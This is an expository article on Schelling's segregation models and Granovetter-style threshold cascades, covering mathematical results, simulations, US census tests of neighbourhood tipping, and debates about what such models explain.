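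This happens because a cluster can spread until it meets another one. The figures here are for *w* = 60, the value in the simulations that accompany the proof. At a demand of one-half, about 46 per cent of people in a random ring are discontented at the start, so clusters of both colours begin everywhere and soon block one another. At a demand of 0.38, only about one person in 400 is discontented. When that person leaves, neighbours of the same colour may become discontented and leave too, and the other colour spreads a long way before it meets a cluster that started somewhere else. At a demand of 0.3, discontented people are rarer still, and stretches that no disturbance can alter are much more common than they are, so any change is quickly contained. At the threshold of 0.3531, discontented people and unalterable stretches are about equally rare.

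Proofs for a two-dimensional grid came later and use a different rule for moving. A discontented person leaves the city and somebody of the other colour takes over the home, so the number of each colour can change. These are the results when everyone makes the same demand and *w* is large:

| City | Share of like neighbours demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | below about 0.3531 | almost nobody moves |
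| Ring | about 0.3531 to ½ | clusters exponentially long in *w* |
| Ring | exactly ½ | average cluster at most of order *w*² |
| Ring | above ½ | complete segregation |
| Grid | below ¼ | almost no home changes colour |
| Grid | about 0.344 to 0.433 | exponentially large regions, almost all one colour |
| Grid | about 0.433 to 0.567, except ½ | exponentially large regions, all one colour |
| Grid | about 0.567 to 0.656 | exponentially large regions, almost all one colour |
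| Grid | above ¾ | almost no home changes colour |

Immorlica and colleagues proved the first result about exponentially large regions, for demands just under one-half. As on the ring, a slightly lower demand gives larger regions. Most discontented people on a grid set off only a few changes nearby, and the large regions grow from rarer places where chance has produced a somewhat stronger local majority. In *Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System*, Omidvar and Franceschetti (2018) widened the range of demands for one-colour regions from about 0.488–0.512 to about 0.433–0.567. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) gives the range for almost one-colour regions, with a lower limit of 11/32, the solution of a quadratic equation. The theorems about large regions on the grid do not cover a demand of exactly one-half, which Schelling used most.

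Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2015), in *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions*, proved the results for demands below ¼ and above ¾, which hold even if the two colours' demands differ. Above ¾ nothing happens because the rule allows a replacement only if the newcomer would be content, and a newcomer of the other colour would be discontented too. They also studied unequal demands between these limits. If blacks demand between 0.3652 (0.3897 in three dimensions) and one-half, and whites demand slightly less, whites take over almost the whole city. If blacks demand 0.40, for example, whites need only demand 0.022 less for this to happen. If blacks demand more than half and whites less than half, no blacks remain. The model does not follow the people who leave, so it does not show whether they are better off elsewhere.

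All these theorems are about neighbourhoods with many people, though Barmpalias and colleagues report that a fairly small *w* is generally enough for a clear outcome in simulations.

### Populations with differing tolerances

The proofs for the ring assume that everyone makes the same demand, and those for the grid allow at most one demand for each colour. Hatna and Benenson (2014), in *Combining segregation and integration*, simulated cities in which agents of the same colour make different demands. Their grid had 2,500 cells, nearly all occupied, and each agent considered the 24 cells around it. When all the agents made the same demand, the city stayed mixed if they wanted fewer than 5 like neighbours out of 24 and segregated if they wanted 5 or more. This tipping point is lower than Schelling's one-third because one contented agent in a hundred also tried to move at each step. A city that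 started out random stayed mixed up to a demand of 7 out of 24 when that movement was switched off. Segregation was slow near the tipping point, taking about 10,000 steps at a demand of 5 compared with 15 or fewer at a demand of 12.

Hatna and Benenson then made half the agents of each colour tolerant, with a low threshold, and the other half intolerant, with a high one. When the low threshold was 5 out of 24 neighbours or less and the high threshold was 16 or more, the city divided into three kinds of area: all blue, all green and mixed. The intolerant agents left the mixed areas for the interior of their own colour's area, where few cells remained empty. The tolerant agents of both colours stayed in the mixed areas, whose size was nearly proportional to the number of tolerant agents.

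Greater intolerance in one half of the population can therefore preserve more mixing overall. When the tolerant agents wanted at least 3 of their 24 neighbours to be like them and the others wanted 12, the city segregated almost completely, because agents who want half their neighbours to be like them are content to stay at the edge of a mixed area instead of leaving it to the tolerant agents. When the others wanted 20, a large mixed area survived. Variety in the thresholds was not enough by itself, since a city with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 24 was mostly segregated, with only small mixed patches. The mixed areas became more distinct as more agents were either very tolerant or very intolerant.

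Xie and Zhou (2012) based their agents' tolerance on a survey in which white Americans differed widely in how many black neighbours they would accept. Hatna and Benenson report that this variation produced less segregation than giving every agent the same tolerance, and that the tolerant agents lived in less segregated neighbourhoods. Xie and Zhou did not say whether separate mixed areas formed.

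People may also sort themselves by values. In *How different homophily preferences mitigate and spur ethnic and value segregation*, Paolillo and Lorenz (2018) made half the agents seek tolerant neighbours rather than neighbours of their own ethnicity. In the ordinary model, where every agent wanted at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to share its ethnicity, an average of 73.5 per cent did. When half the agents wanted at least 30 per cent tolerant neighbours instead, that average fell to 62 per cent. But the population also separated by values. On average, 61 per cent of an agent's neighbours came to share its attitude to ethnicity, up from 50 per cent at the start. When the tolerant agents raised their demand to 60 per cent, they withdrew from the other agents, whose average share of same-ethnicity neighbours rose from 69 to 81 per cent even though their own demand had not changed.

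### How much depends on the rule for moving

Nearly every study of Schelling's model uses its own rules, so Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) compared 54 variants in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*. They changed how agents search for a new place, which places they accept and whether several can share a site, and ran each variant at many population densities and levels of demand for similar neighbours. In 14 variants, the city went from mixed to segregated when demand passed a single threshold, usually between 0.35 and 0.5. In 20, it segregated at a similar threshold but stayed mixed when demand was above a second one, usually between 0.5 and 0.8. In 10, it never segregated noticeably, and the remaining 10 behaved in any of these ways depending on how far the agents searched.

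Distance mattered because agents who search the whole city spread discontent everywhere, while those who take the nearest place disturb only their surroundings. In neighbourhoods of radius 10, the lower threshold was about 0.35 when agents searched at random and 0.45 when they took the nearest place. This threshold falls in smaller neighbourhoods because chance makes more of them lopsided at the start and each move changes them more. With Schelling's rule and eight neighbours, it was about 0.3.

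Above the second threshold, the city stays mixed but almost all agents are discontented. If agents accept only places that fully meet their demand, they find hardly any in a random city and stay where they are. If they move to any empty site, they keep moving and spoil the neighbourhoods of the few who have found a good place. Paolillo and Lorenz's agents moved in this second way, and at demands above 70 per cent the share of contented agents fell from all to almost none. Boke and colleagues then let agents accept any place better than their present one, even if it fell short of their demand. The second threshold disappeared because agents could now move step by step towards neighbours of their own kind, and the city segregated at high demands too.

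## Whether the checkerboard explains real cities

Because the outcome depends heavily on the rule for moving, researchers have tried to find out what real residents want and whether their neighbourhoods change as Schelling's models predict. Most of this work concerns the United States, where the census records the racial make-up of small areas every ten years. It addresses both whether mild preferences could segregate a city and whether they did segregate American cities.

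### What residents say they want

Some surveys ask people which racial mixtures they would accept in a neighbourhood. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) reports that most whites in these surveys would not tolerate a neighbourhood more than 20 per cent black, while most blacks preferred one at least 50 per cent black. If these figures are minimum demands, no mixture suits both groups, so the preferences are not mild in the sense that makes Schelling's result surprising. But such preferences have softened, as *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009) shows by citing polls in which the share of whites who would move if black people came to their neighbourhood in great numbers fell from 73 per cent in 1966 to 25 per cent in 1997.

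In 1991 the geographer William Clark tested Schelling's model against survey data and argued that real preferences closely resembled those Schelling had assumed. Bruch and Mare objected that Clark had assumed people act on thresholds. Someone with a threshold of one-half sees no difference between a neighbourhood where 10 per cent of residents are like them and one where 49 per cent are. But the survey answers that Bruch and Mare examined changed gradually with the mix of residents.

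Bruch and Mare therefore simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them vacant, and reported that it became segregated when residents had threshold preferences but not when their preferences were gradual. They argued that a few people always move by chance into areas where their own group is scarce. If preferences are gradual, each arrival makes the area slightly more attractive to others of that group, so more follow. If everyone has a threshold, the first arrivals make no difference to anybody. They concluded that racial preferences alone might not account for American segregation, and the paper won three prizes.

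The result was wrong. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, wrote the program twice, in different programming languages, and both versions contradicted it. In the model, a mover chooses a vacant home *j* with probability

*e*^(*βF*(*x*ⱼ)) / Σ *e*^(*βF*(*x*ₖ))

where *x* is the share of the mover's own group around a home and the sum runs over all the homes available. For gradual preferences, *F*(*x*) is simply *x*. For a threshold, it is 1 if *x* is at least one-half and 0 otherwise. The number *β* is the weight of preference relative to chance. At 0 people choose at random, and at very high values they always take the best home they can find.

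Bruch and Mare published their result for gradual preferences at *β* = 1, where chance has a very large effect on which home a person chooses. If half the vacant homes fall below a person's threshold, that person still picks one of them 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under pure chance.

A city with only two areas shows why this matters. Suppose that there are as many blacks as whites, that all the whites start in the first area and that all the blacks start in the second. If *m* is the share of whites who live in the first area, the share in the next round is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(2*m* − 1))), and the blacks mirror this in the second area:

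| Round | White share of the first area, *β* = 1 | White share of the first area, *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The outcome changes at *β* = 2. Below that value, chance moves build on one another until the areas are evenly mixed, as Bruch and Mare described, but above it preferences are strong enough that most agents who stray move back. On the full grid, both kinds of preference produced what Bruch and Mare themselves called high segregation at every value of *β* above 3, and so did preferences estimated from surveys.

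Van de Rijt and colleagues also simulated agents who, like those in Zhang's model, prefer an even mix. These agents segregated too when chance played little part. Agents who were equally happy with any own-group share from one-quarter to three-quarters stayed mixed, so threshold preferences can also preserve integration.

In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare acknowledged an error in their code. They conceded that gradual preferences segregate a city if people respond to them strongly enough, and that the preferences in a Detroit survey are consistent with high segregation. They still argued that the shape of preferences matters. With little randomness, for example, gradual preferences segregate a city faster than thresholds do, because people already in a local majority keep moving to areas where the majority is larger. But they denied that the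 city ends up more segregated. Van de Rijt and colleagues had compared the two after a million steps, so a difference in speed may explain some of the gap they found.

Bruch and Mare added that the black respondents in the survey wanted a level of integration consistent with very low segregation. People's reported preferences do seem strong enough to segregate a city, but much of that strength comes from white respondents who would accept few black neighbours.

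### Whether neighbourhoods tip

Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model predicts that an area changes abruptly once it passes a tipping point. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for such points in up to 114 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. They studied about 40,000 census tracts of around 4,000 people each, and counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority residents.

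"Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation" used a random two-thirds of the tracts in each city and decade to estimate a candidate tipping point, the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. It used the remaining third to test whether white population growth dropped at that share. The split guards against a false positive, because anyone who searches noisy data for a sudden drop will find one somewhere.

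The tipping points ranged from a minority share of about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. White population growth over the decade was lower in tracts just beyond the tipping point than in tracts just short of it. The difference was 12 per cent of a tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14 per cent in the 1980s and 7 per cent in the 1990s. Rents and house prices hardly reacted.

White attitudes also mattered, as the model predicts. Using a national survey, Card and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, a city with San Diego's attitudes to contact between races would tip at a minority share about 7.5 percentage points higher than one with Memphis's. In *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, Blair (2023) estimates tipping points for 38,000 tracts and emphasises that white flight also depends on which other places are open to the households that might leave.

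In other respects the findings look less like Schelling's model. Minority growth barely changed at the tipping point. Total population growth fell, because builders put up fewer homes in tracts that had passed it. One group replaced the other only in tracts with little land left to build on. In those tracts in the 1990s, white growth dropped by 4.7 points and minority growth rose by the same amount. In a companion paper, *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?*, Card, Mas and Rothstein found that mixed tracts below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents rather than unravelling.

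Easterly used the same census data and found that the model largely failed. If *w* is the white share of a neighbourhood and *F*(*w*) is the share of whites willing to live there, then in Easterly's version the white share changes by *F*(*w*) − *w*. This change is zero at a tipping point, positive just above it and negative just below it. The model therefore predicts that the whitest tracts stay white while more mixed ones lose their white residents, but the largest falls in white share between 1970 and 2000 came in tracts that had been mostly white at the start. When Easterly let the curve of *F*(*w*) − *w* shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

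Both results can be true, because an abrupt local drop need not lead to complete turnover. Easterly gives the example of three equal groups of whites who demand white shares of 30, 60 and 90 per cent, each of which is a tipping point. If the white share slips just below 90 per cent, only the most demanding third leave, and the neighbourhood settles at two-thirds white. Card and colleagues' method would detect the drop without showing where it ends.

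However, Easterly's test is hard for the model to pass. The nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled over the thirty years while the white population grew by 15 per cent, so white shares were bound to fall in most places. Card and colleagues compared each tract with the average for its city, which makes it easier to see whites avoiding some tracts in favour of others.

In the checkerboard model, unlike the bounded-neighbourhood model, people react to neighbours across census boundaries. It therefore predicts that similar areas will form large clusters and that change will occur at the clusters' edges. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, compared these predictions with data on more than 100 metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000 and found strong support for the checkerboard. Adjacent tracts with the same largest group formed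 large clusters, and drastic racial change was concentrated along the clusters' borders.

Davis and colleagues then repeated Card and colleagues' analysis separately for different parts of the city. The suburbs had a large drop at the tipping point in the first two decades, but this was because whites were moving into remote tracts with few minority residents, not because they were leaving mixed ones. In urban tracts far from minority clusters, the drop was zero in the first two decades and small in the third. Near the clusters, where most of the drastic change occurred, it averaged only about 5 per cent. Card and colleagues had found the strongest tipping far from existing minority areas, which Davis and colleagues attribute largely to this white movement into the suburbs. On this evidence, the checkerboard describes fairly well where American neighbourhoods changed, but sudden tipping accounts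 for little of the change.

### Law, lending and violence

A model can reproduce the pattern of segregation in a city without correctly explaining its cause. In the online note *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation as actually practiced in America."

There is strong historical evidence that collective action helped segregate American cities. Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017) describes cities that zoned land by race, deeds that forbade sale to black buyers, a federal agency that refused to insure mortgages in black districts, and mobs that attacked black families who moved into white ones. In *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (1999), the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor concluded from house prices and surveys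 of attitudes that whites kept blacks out by collective action in the middle of the twentieth century. By 1990, they found, those barriers had given way to separate decisions by individual whites, who paid more than blacks did to live in mostly white areas. Schelling's models are about separate decisions, so they fit the later period better, but by then the cities were already segregated.

Schelling suggested that individual choice might rank third as a social concern because organised segregation violates civil rights and economic segregation raises questions of fairness. He left open which of the three had separated more people, and doubted that anyone could draw clear lines between them. Fear of punishment, for example, can keep people out of an area even if nobody would punish them. Differences in income might separate two groups just enough to make people conscious of colour, and discrimination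 could then complete the separation. The separation might persist even after the differences in income were gone, an effect called hysteresis.

Law and violence could have had the same kind of lasting effect. If they created all-white and all-black areas, even mild preferences could keep those areas as they were after the laws had gone, because nobody wants to be the first to move. The record since the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which banned discrimination in housing, fits this only in part. One common measure of segregation is the share of either group that would have to move for both to be spread evenly across neighbourhoods. Easterly reports that this share fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 53 per cent in 2000 for whites and nonwhites. So preferences did not hold segregation at its old level, though much of it remained. Davis and colleagues point out that housing discrimination has not disappeared,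 which could explain some of the remaining segregation even if past laws and violence had no lasting effect.

Segregation can be judged a collective harm by an outside standard, whatever causes it. Logan and Parman (2025), in *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, call it a central factor in the gaps between racial groups, since where people live affects their access to schools, jobs and health care. But the remedy depends on the cause. Enforcing the law against discrimination would do little about a pattern that residents' separate choices sustain. Where lenders turn buyers away, persuading residents to be more tolerant would not help those buyers much.

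### Credible worlds and rival explanations

Schelling's model leaves out much of the history, but the economist Robert Sugden argues in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that we can still learn from it. He compares such models to realistic novels, whose characters are invented but could exist. Schelling's boards are imaginary cities of this kind. In them, mild preferences produce strong segregation, and the borders between groups shift over time. Real cities have both features, so Sugden thinks it credible that mild preferences cause them there too.

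Davis and colleagues' maps support the claim about borders. But the inference depends on ruling out other causes, which can produce the same borders. *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, models households that sort by income through the housing market. In that model too, change is concentrated at the edges of clusters.

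Different processes can lead to the same result, as Sakoda's and Schelling's boards have already illustrated. This problem is called equifinality. Separate blocks can result from mild preferences or from a law that forbids mixing. A modeller who adjusts a rule until the simulated map resembles Chicago has found one rule that produces the pattern, and there may be dozens of others.

Philosophers of science often describe Schelling's result as a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it shows a mechanism could produce a pattern without showing that it did. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat, in *Understanding with Theoretical Models* (2014), argue that such explanations are useful because they give investigators more possible causes to consider. They also argue that the checkerboard should be judged as part of a family of models, since researchers can compare the variants to learn what would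 happen if people had different preferences or moved in a different way. Easterly similarly praises the model for showing that tipping could occur but rejects it as an account of real neighbourhoods.

Till Grüne-Yanoff, in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009), is more doubtful about credibility. He argues that a model, however plausible, gives no grounds for a conclusion about a real city unless someone has shown that it resembles one. On this view, the checkerboard can still correct a belief about what segregation requires. Someone who was sure that segregation must come from strong hostility between groups has good reason to be less sure after trying the model, whether or not it resembles a real city. A reader who never held that belief learns nothing from it.

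To show that a possible cause of segregation actually operates, researchers need evidence about individual moves as well as the final map. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) compares homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race right next door with homeowners who got one slightly farther along the same block. People on one block share the same schools and much the same housing market, so a difference in how often they move is likely to reflect how close the newcomer lives. Both black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door, so both groups behave somewhat like Schelling's counters. Equifinality is still a problem for individual moves, however, because a homeowner who merely dislikes being outnumbered and one who wants no neighbours of another race might both have moved.

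## How small differences in thresholds start or stop a cascade

In Schelling's bounded neighbourhood, one departure can set off the next until a whole group has gone. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have already made it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) mentions strikes, voting, the adoption of birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture, but mostly writes about riots. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must riot before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks, which shrink as the riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. People with a threshold of 0 riot even if nobody else does, and Granovetter calls them instigators.

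### A crowd of 100 people

Suppose 100 people are milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but no one else will join until at least two people are rioting, so the riot ends with one rioter.

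The two crowds are identical except for one of their 100 people, but Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the crowd that riots as radicals and reporting of the other that "a demented troublemaker broke a window while a group of solid citizens looked on." Even in the crowd that riots, only one person would have started a riot, and half would not have joined until at least 50 others were rioting.

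The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people will act. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) compares two groups of ten people, each with an average threshold of 4.5. In one, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and everyone acts. In the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the first five act at once and the others never do.

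### From thresholds to an outcome

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share rioting at time *t*. In the next round, the rioters are the people whose thresholds the present riot satisfies, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

The riot stops growing when *r* = *F*(*r*), which is called a fixed point. On a graph, fixed points are where the curve of *F*(*x*) meets the 45-degree line *y* = *x*. Where the curve is above the line, more people are willing to riot than are rioting, so the riot grows. It stops where the curve first crosses the line from above.

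Granovetter applied this to a crowd whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 25 per cent. Anyone whose threshold falls below zero counts as an instigator. When the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the thresholds, is small, few people riot. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. Here is what the rule gives on either side of that value:

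| Round | Share rioting, standard deviation 12 | Share rioting, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.7% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 100% |

The two crowds start with almost the same share of instigators. With a standard deviation of 12, the curve drops below the line at about 4 per cent and rises above it again at about 8.6 per cent. The riot stops at the lower crossing. The upper one is a tipping point: if some outside event brought 9 per cent of the crowd into the riot, nearly everyone else would follow. As the spread increases, the two crossings move together and then disappear, which leaves nothing to stop the riot. (If the spread goes on increasing, participation falls back towards 50 per cent, because almost half the crowd then has thresholds too high for any riot to satisfy.)

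Schelling had worked with similar curves. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling looked for all possible equilibria, while Granovetter asked which one a crowd reaches if it starts with nobody acting. That question revealed the sudden jump. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for it, and thought observers would never attribute such a large effect to such a small cause.

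### Crowds that gather by chance

A real crowd is unlikely to have exactly one person at every threshold. Granovetter therefore imagined a city in which 1 per cent of residents have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37 per cent chance of containing no instigator, in which case nothing happens. It has about a 14 per cent chance of containing one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. So just over half of these crowds produce no rioter or only one.

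Two cities with identical residents could therefore have very different histories. Suppose each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. A town with one gathering will probably have no riot, but a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance of avoiding one. Granovetter suggested that this might explain the sociologist Seymour Spilerman's finding that the size of a city's black population predicted the number and severity of its racial disorders in the 1960s much better than other features of the city did.

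In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, the physicist José Fontanari (2026) calculates the exact odds for a crowd that is certain to include one instigator. If the other thresholds are random and every value is equally likely, the average share of a large crowd that ends up active is about √(π/(2*N*)), where *N* is the size of the crowd. This is about 12.5 per cent for 100 people and 1.25 per cent for 10,000. Fontanari's formula also gives a 37 per cent chance that the instigator in a crowd of 100 acts alone and a 1 per cent chance that everybody joins.

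Everybody rarely joins because the cascade needs a willing recruit at every step. The first recruit must be willing to join one person, the next to join two, and so on. Even if many people in a crowd have fairly low thresholds, the cascade can still stop at a gap between thresholds. The domino riot is therefore possible but unusual in a crowd with evenly spread thresholds. For many other distributions of thresholds, Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, finds that the probability of one instigator setting off a large cascade falls exponentially as the population grows.

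### Who is worse off

A person's threshold shows when they will act, but not how much they like the result. Granovetter points out that a cascade may therefore leave most participants worse off even though their thresholds don't show it. One example comes from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most did not think crime was right or even particularly want to commit it, but none could admit this without losing status. Each boy had a low threshold for stealing cars because refusing after others had joined in would have hurt his standing. Only the interviews showed that the outcome was bad by the boys' own standards.

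A group can also be worse off because a cascade does not start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Everyone is eager to act and needs to see only one other person do so, but they all wait because there is no instigator. The crowd of 100 with evenly spaced thresholds is far less eager to act, with an average threshold of 49.5, yet everyone in it acts.

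### Cascades on a network

Everyone in Granovetter's square sees everyone else and gives them equal weight. Granovetter also tried counting friends twice. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd where 48 out of 100 are rioting. If 15 of the person's 20 friends there are rioting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. When Granovetter's co-workers added friendships to simulations of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the riot usually collapsed. For most of the settings they tried, the most common result was a single rioter.

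In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), agents are linked at random and see only their own contacts. At the start, a single agent is on. Each other agent switches on when at least a share *φ* of its contacts are on, and then stays on.

In a large network with few links per agent, hardly anyone has two active contacts at first. The cascade can therefore spread only through agents who respond to a single active contact, those with no more than 1/*φ* contacts. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. If the threshold *φ* is 0.18, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable, because one in five is 20 per cent, but an agent with six is not, because one in six is less than 17 per cent.

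Whether the cascade grows depends on how many further agents each exposed agent goes on to expose. Let *z* be the average number of contacts, *p*ₖ the share of agents with *k* contacts, and *ρ*ₖ the probability that such an agent is vulnerable. A random link leads to an agent with *k* contacts with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*, since agents with more contacts are at the end of more links. If that agent is vulnerable, it switches on and exposes its *k* − 1 other contacts. A global cascade, meaning one that covers a sizeable share of even an enormous network, is therefore possible when

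Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρ*ₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

Dividing the sum by *z* gives the average number of new agents that each exposed agent exposes, and the cascade can keep growing if this is more than 1. If everyone's threshold is 0.18 and any two agents are equally likely to be linked, the numbers are:

| Average number of contacts | New agents exposed by each exposed agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
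| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Global cascades are possible between about 1 and 5.8 contacts per agent. Below this range, the network is split into small pieces. Above it, most agents have so many contacts that one active contact does not activate them.

Global cascades are harder to predict at the upper end of the range. Most shocks there hit agents with six or more contacts and die out at once. But a thin cluster of vulnerable agents still runs through the network, and when a shock occasionally lands in or next to it, the whole cluster switches on. Agents who would have ignored one active contact now have two or three, so they switch on as well, and their many links spread the cascade to almost the whole network. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts, slightly above the calculated limit, which is exact only for an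 infinite network. One shock produced a global cascade, which covered the entire network. Nothing distinguished that shock from the other 999 beforehand. Surviving hundreds of shocks is therefore weak evidence that such a network will survive the next.

Near the lower end of the range, cascades of all sizes occur, and agents with unusually many contacts are much more likely than others to start large ones. Near the upper end, it matters less who starts. Global cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when thresholds vary more, because some agents combine a low threshold with many contacts. But the network resists random shocks better when the number of contacts varies more, because agents who are vulnerable only because they have few contacts can influence few others. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) adds that even a population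 with many low-threshold agents may not support a large cascade if those agents are not linked to one another.

Watts's condition applies to very small shocks. If enough agents are active at the start, large cascades can occur at any threshold, as *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes. Harris and Topaz therefore ask when an institution can withstand any shock that pushes up to a given number of its members into harmful conduct, such as fraudulent reporting. In their model, nobody does harm without pressure, and anyone who starts does not stop. Suppose an employee gives in at 5 units of pressure, and the three most influential colleagues exert 2, 2 and 1. The employee can resist any two of them, who together exert at most 4, but gives in to all three. If every member can resist any two colleagues, the institution can withstand any shock to two people, because nobody else starts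 doing harm.

This safety makes coordination harder. Members of an institution have to respond to one another to coordinate their work, but this also exposes them to pressure to do harm. Harris and Topaz prove that an institution may be unable to coordinate as much as it needs to while protecting its most exposed members.

### Random error and predictability

In all these models, people act at the exact moment their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption. In their version, a person with threshold *T* acts with probability

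1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *L* is the percentage of the group that acted in the previous round and *m* controls how closely people follow their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level acts anyway 12 per cent of the time, and someone 20 points short does so 2 per cent of the time. People make the opposite error just as often, holding back or dropping out when their threshold has been passed. The average error rate is 3 per cent.

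Errors by individuals can, surprisingly, make a group easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko tested the effect of errors where Granovetter's model is most erratic, using random groups of 100 people whose thresholds had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed, but with errors, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds.

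Errors help cascades spread because a gap in the thresholds no longer stops a cascade permanently. If nobody has a threshold of 1, somebody with a threshold of 2 or 3 will soon act too early, and the cascade continues from there. People who wrongly hold back have less effect, since participation is already past their threshold and they will probably act in the next round. The result was much the same when people had sharp thresholds instead of the smooth curve and did the wrong thing 3 per cent of the time.

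Group size makes a large difference. With 1,000 people, participation was complete within 10 rounds. With 10 people, outcomes were still almost as scattered after 100 rounds as they were without error, because small random groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people to bridge them. The distribution of thresholds also matters. When Macy and Evtushenko removed one person at random from the evenly spaced crowd, error made the result only modestly easier to predict, and average participation stayed at around half. The curve of *F* for that crowd runs along the 45-degree line, so participation has no tendency to keep rising towards 100 after errors have carried it past a gap.

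Error can also make outcomes less predictable. If thresholds are high and instigators are scarce, a group without error reliably does nothing. With error, somebody occasionally acts unprompted and sets off a cascade, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. They suggest it may explain surprises like the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread from Tunisia in late 2010. In their simulations, error never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

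These results weaken Granovetter's claim that a crowd's behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who knows the preferences of the population it comes from. For large groups with fairly low thresholds, that unpredictability came largely from assuming that people never make mistakes. But the groups needed time to get past the gaps in their thresholds, and a real crowd may go home or meet the police before then. The results don't weaken his other claim, that an observer cannot infer people's preferences from what the group did. A group in which the typical person wants to see a quarter of the others act first still ends with everyone acting.

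Experiments on popularity have led to a similar debate. In *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reports an experiment that continued until people's choices settled down, and the better option eventually won in every trial. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) identifies when this fails. If a slight majority for one of two items sways people more than the difference in quality does, the group can lock in to the worse item. If it sways them less, the group corrects itself. (People may follow a majority because they take it as evidence about quality, which a threshold model does not require.)

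### What thresholds leave out

Predicting behavior with a threshold model requires knowing people's thresholds, which are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes David Dozier's attempt to estimate them using records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the estimates explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter urges caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance.

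Social scientists have applied threshold models most prominently to uprisings. Timur Kuran and Susanne Lohmann used them to explain the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, in which each act of dissent showed other discontented people that they were not alone. After 2011 many commentators explained the Arab Spring the same way and gave social media much of the credit. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that such accounts leave out organisations, institutions, shared identity and the symbolism of protest. These are hard to express as a network of individuals, so modellers ignore them without having shown that they are unimportant.

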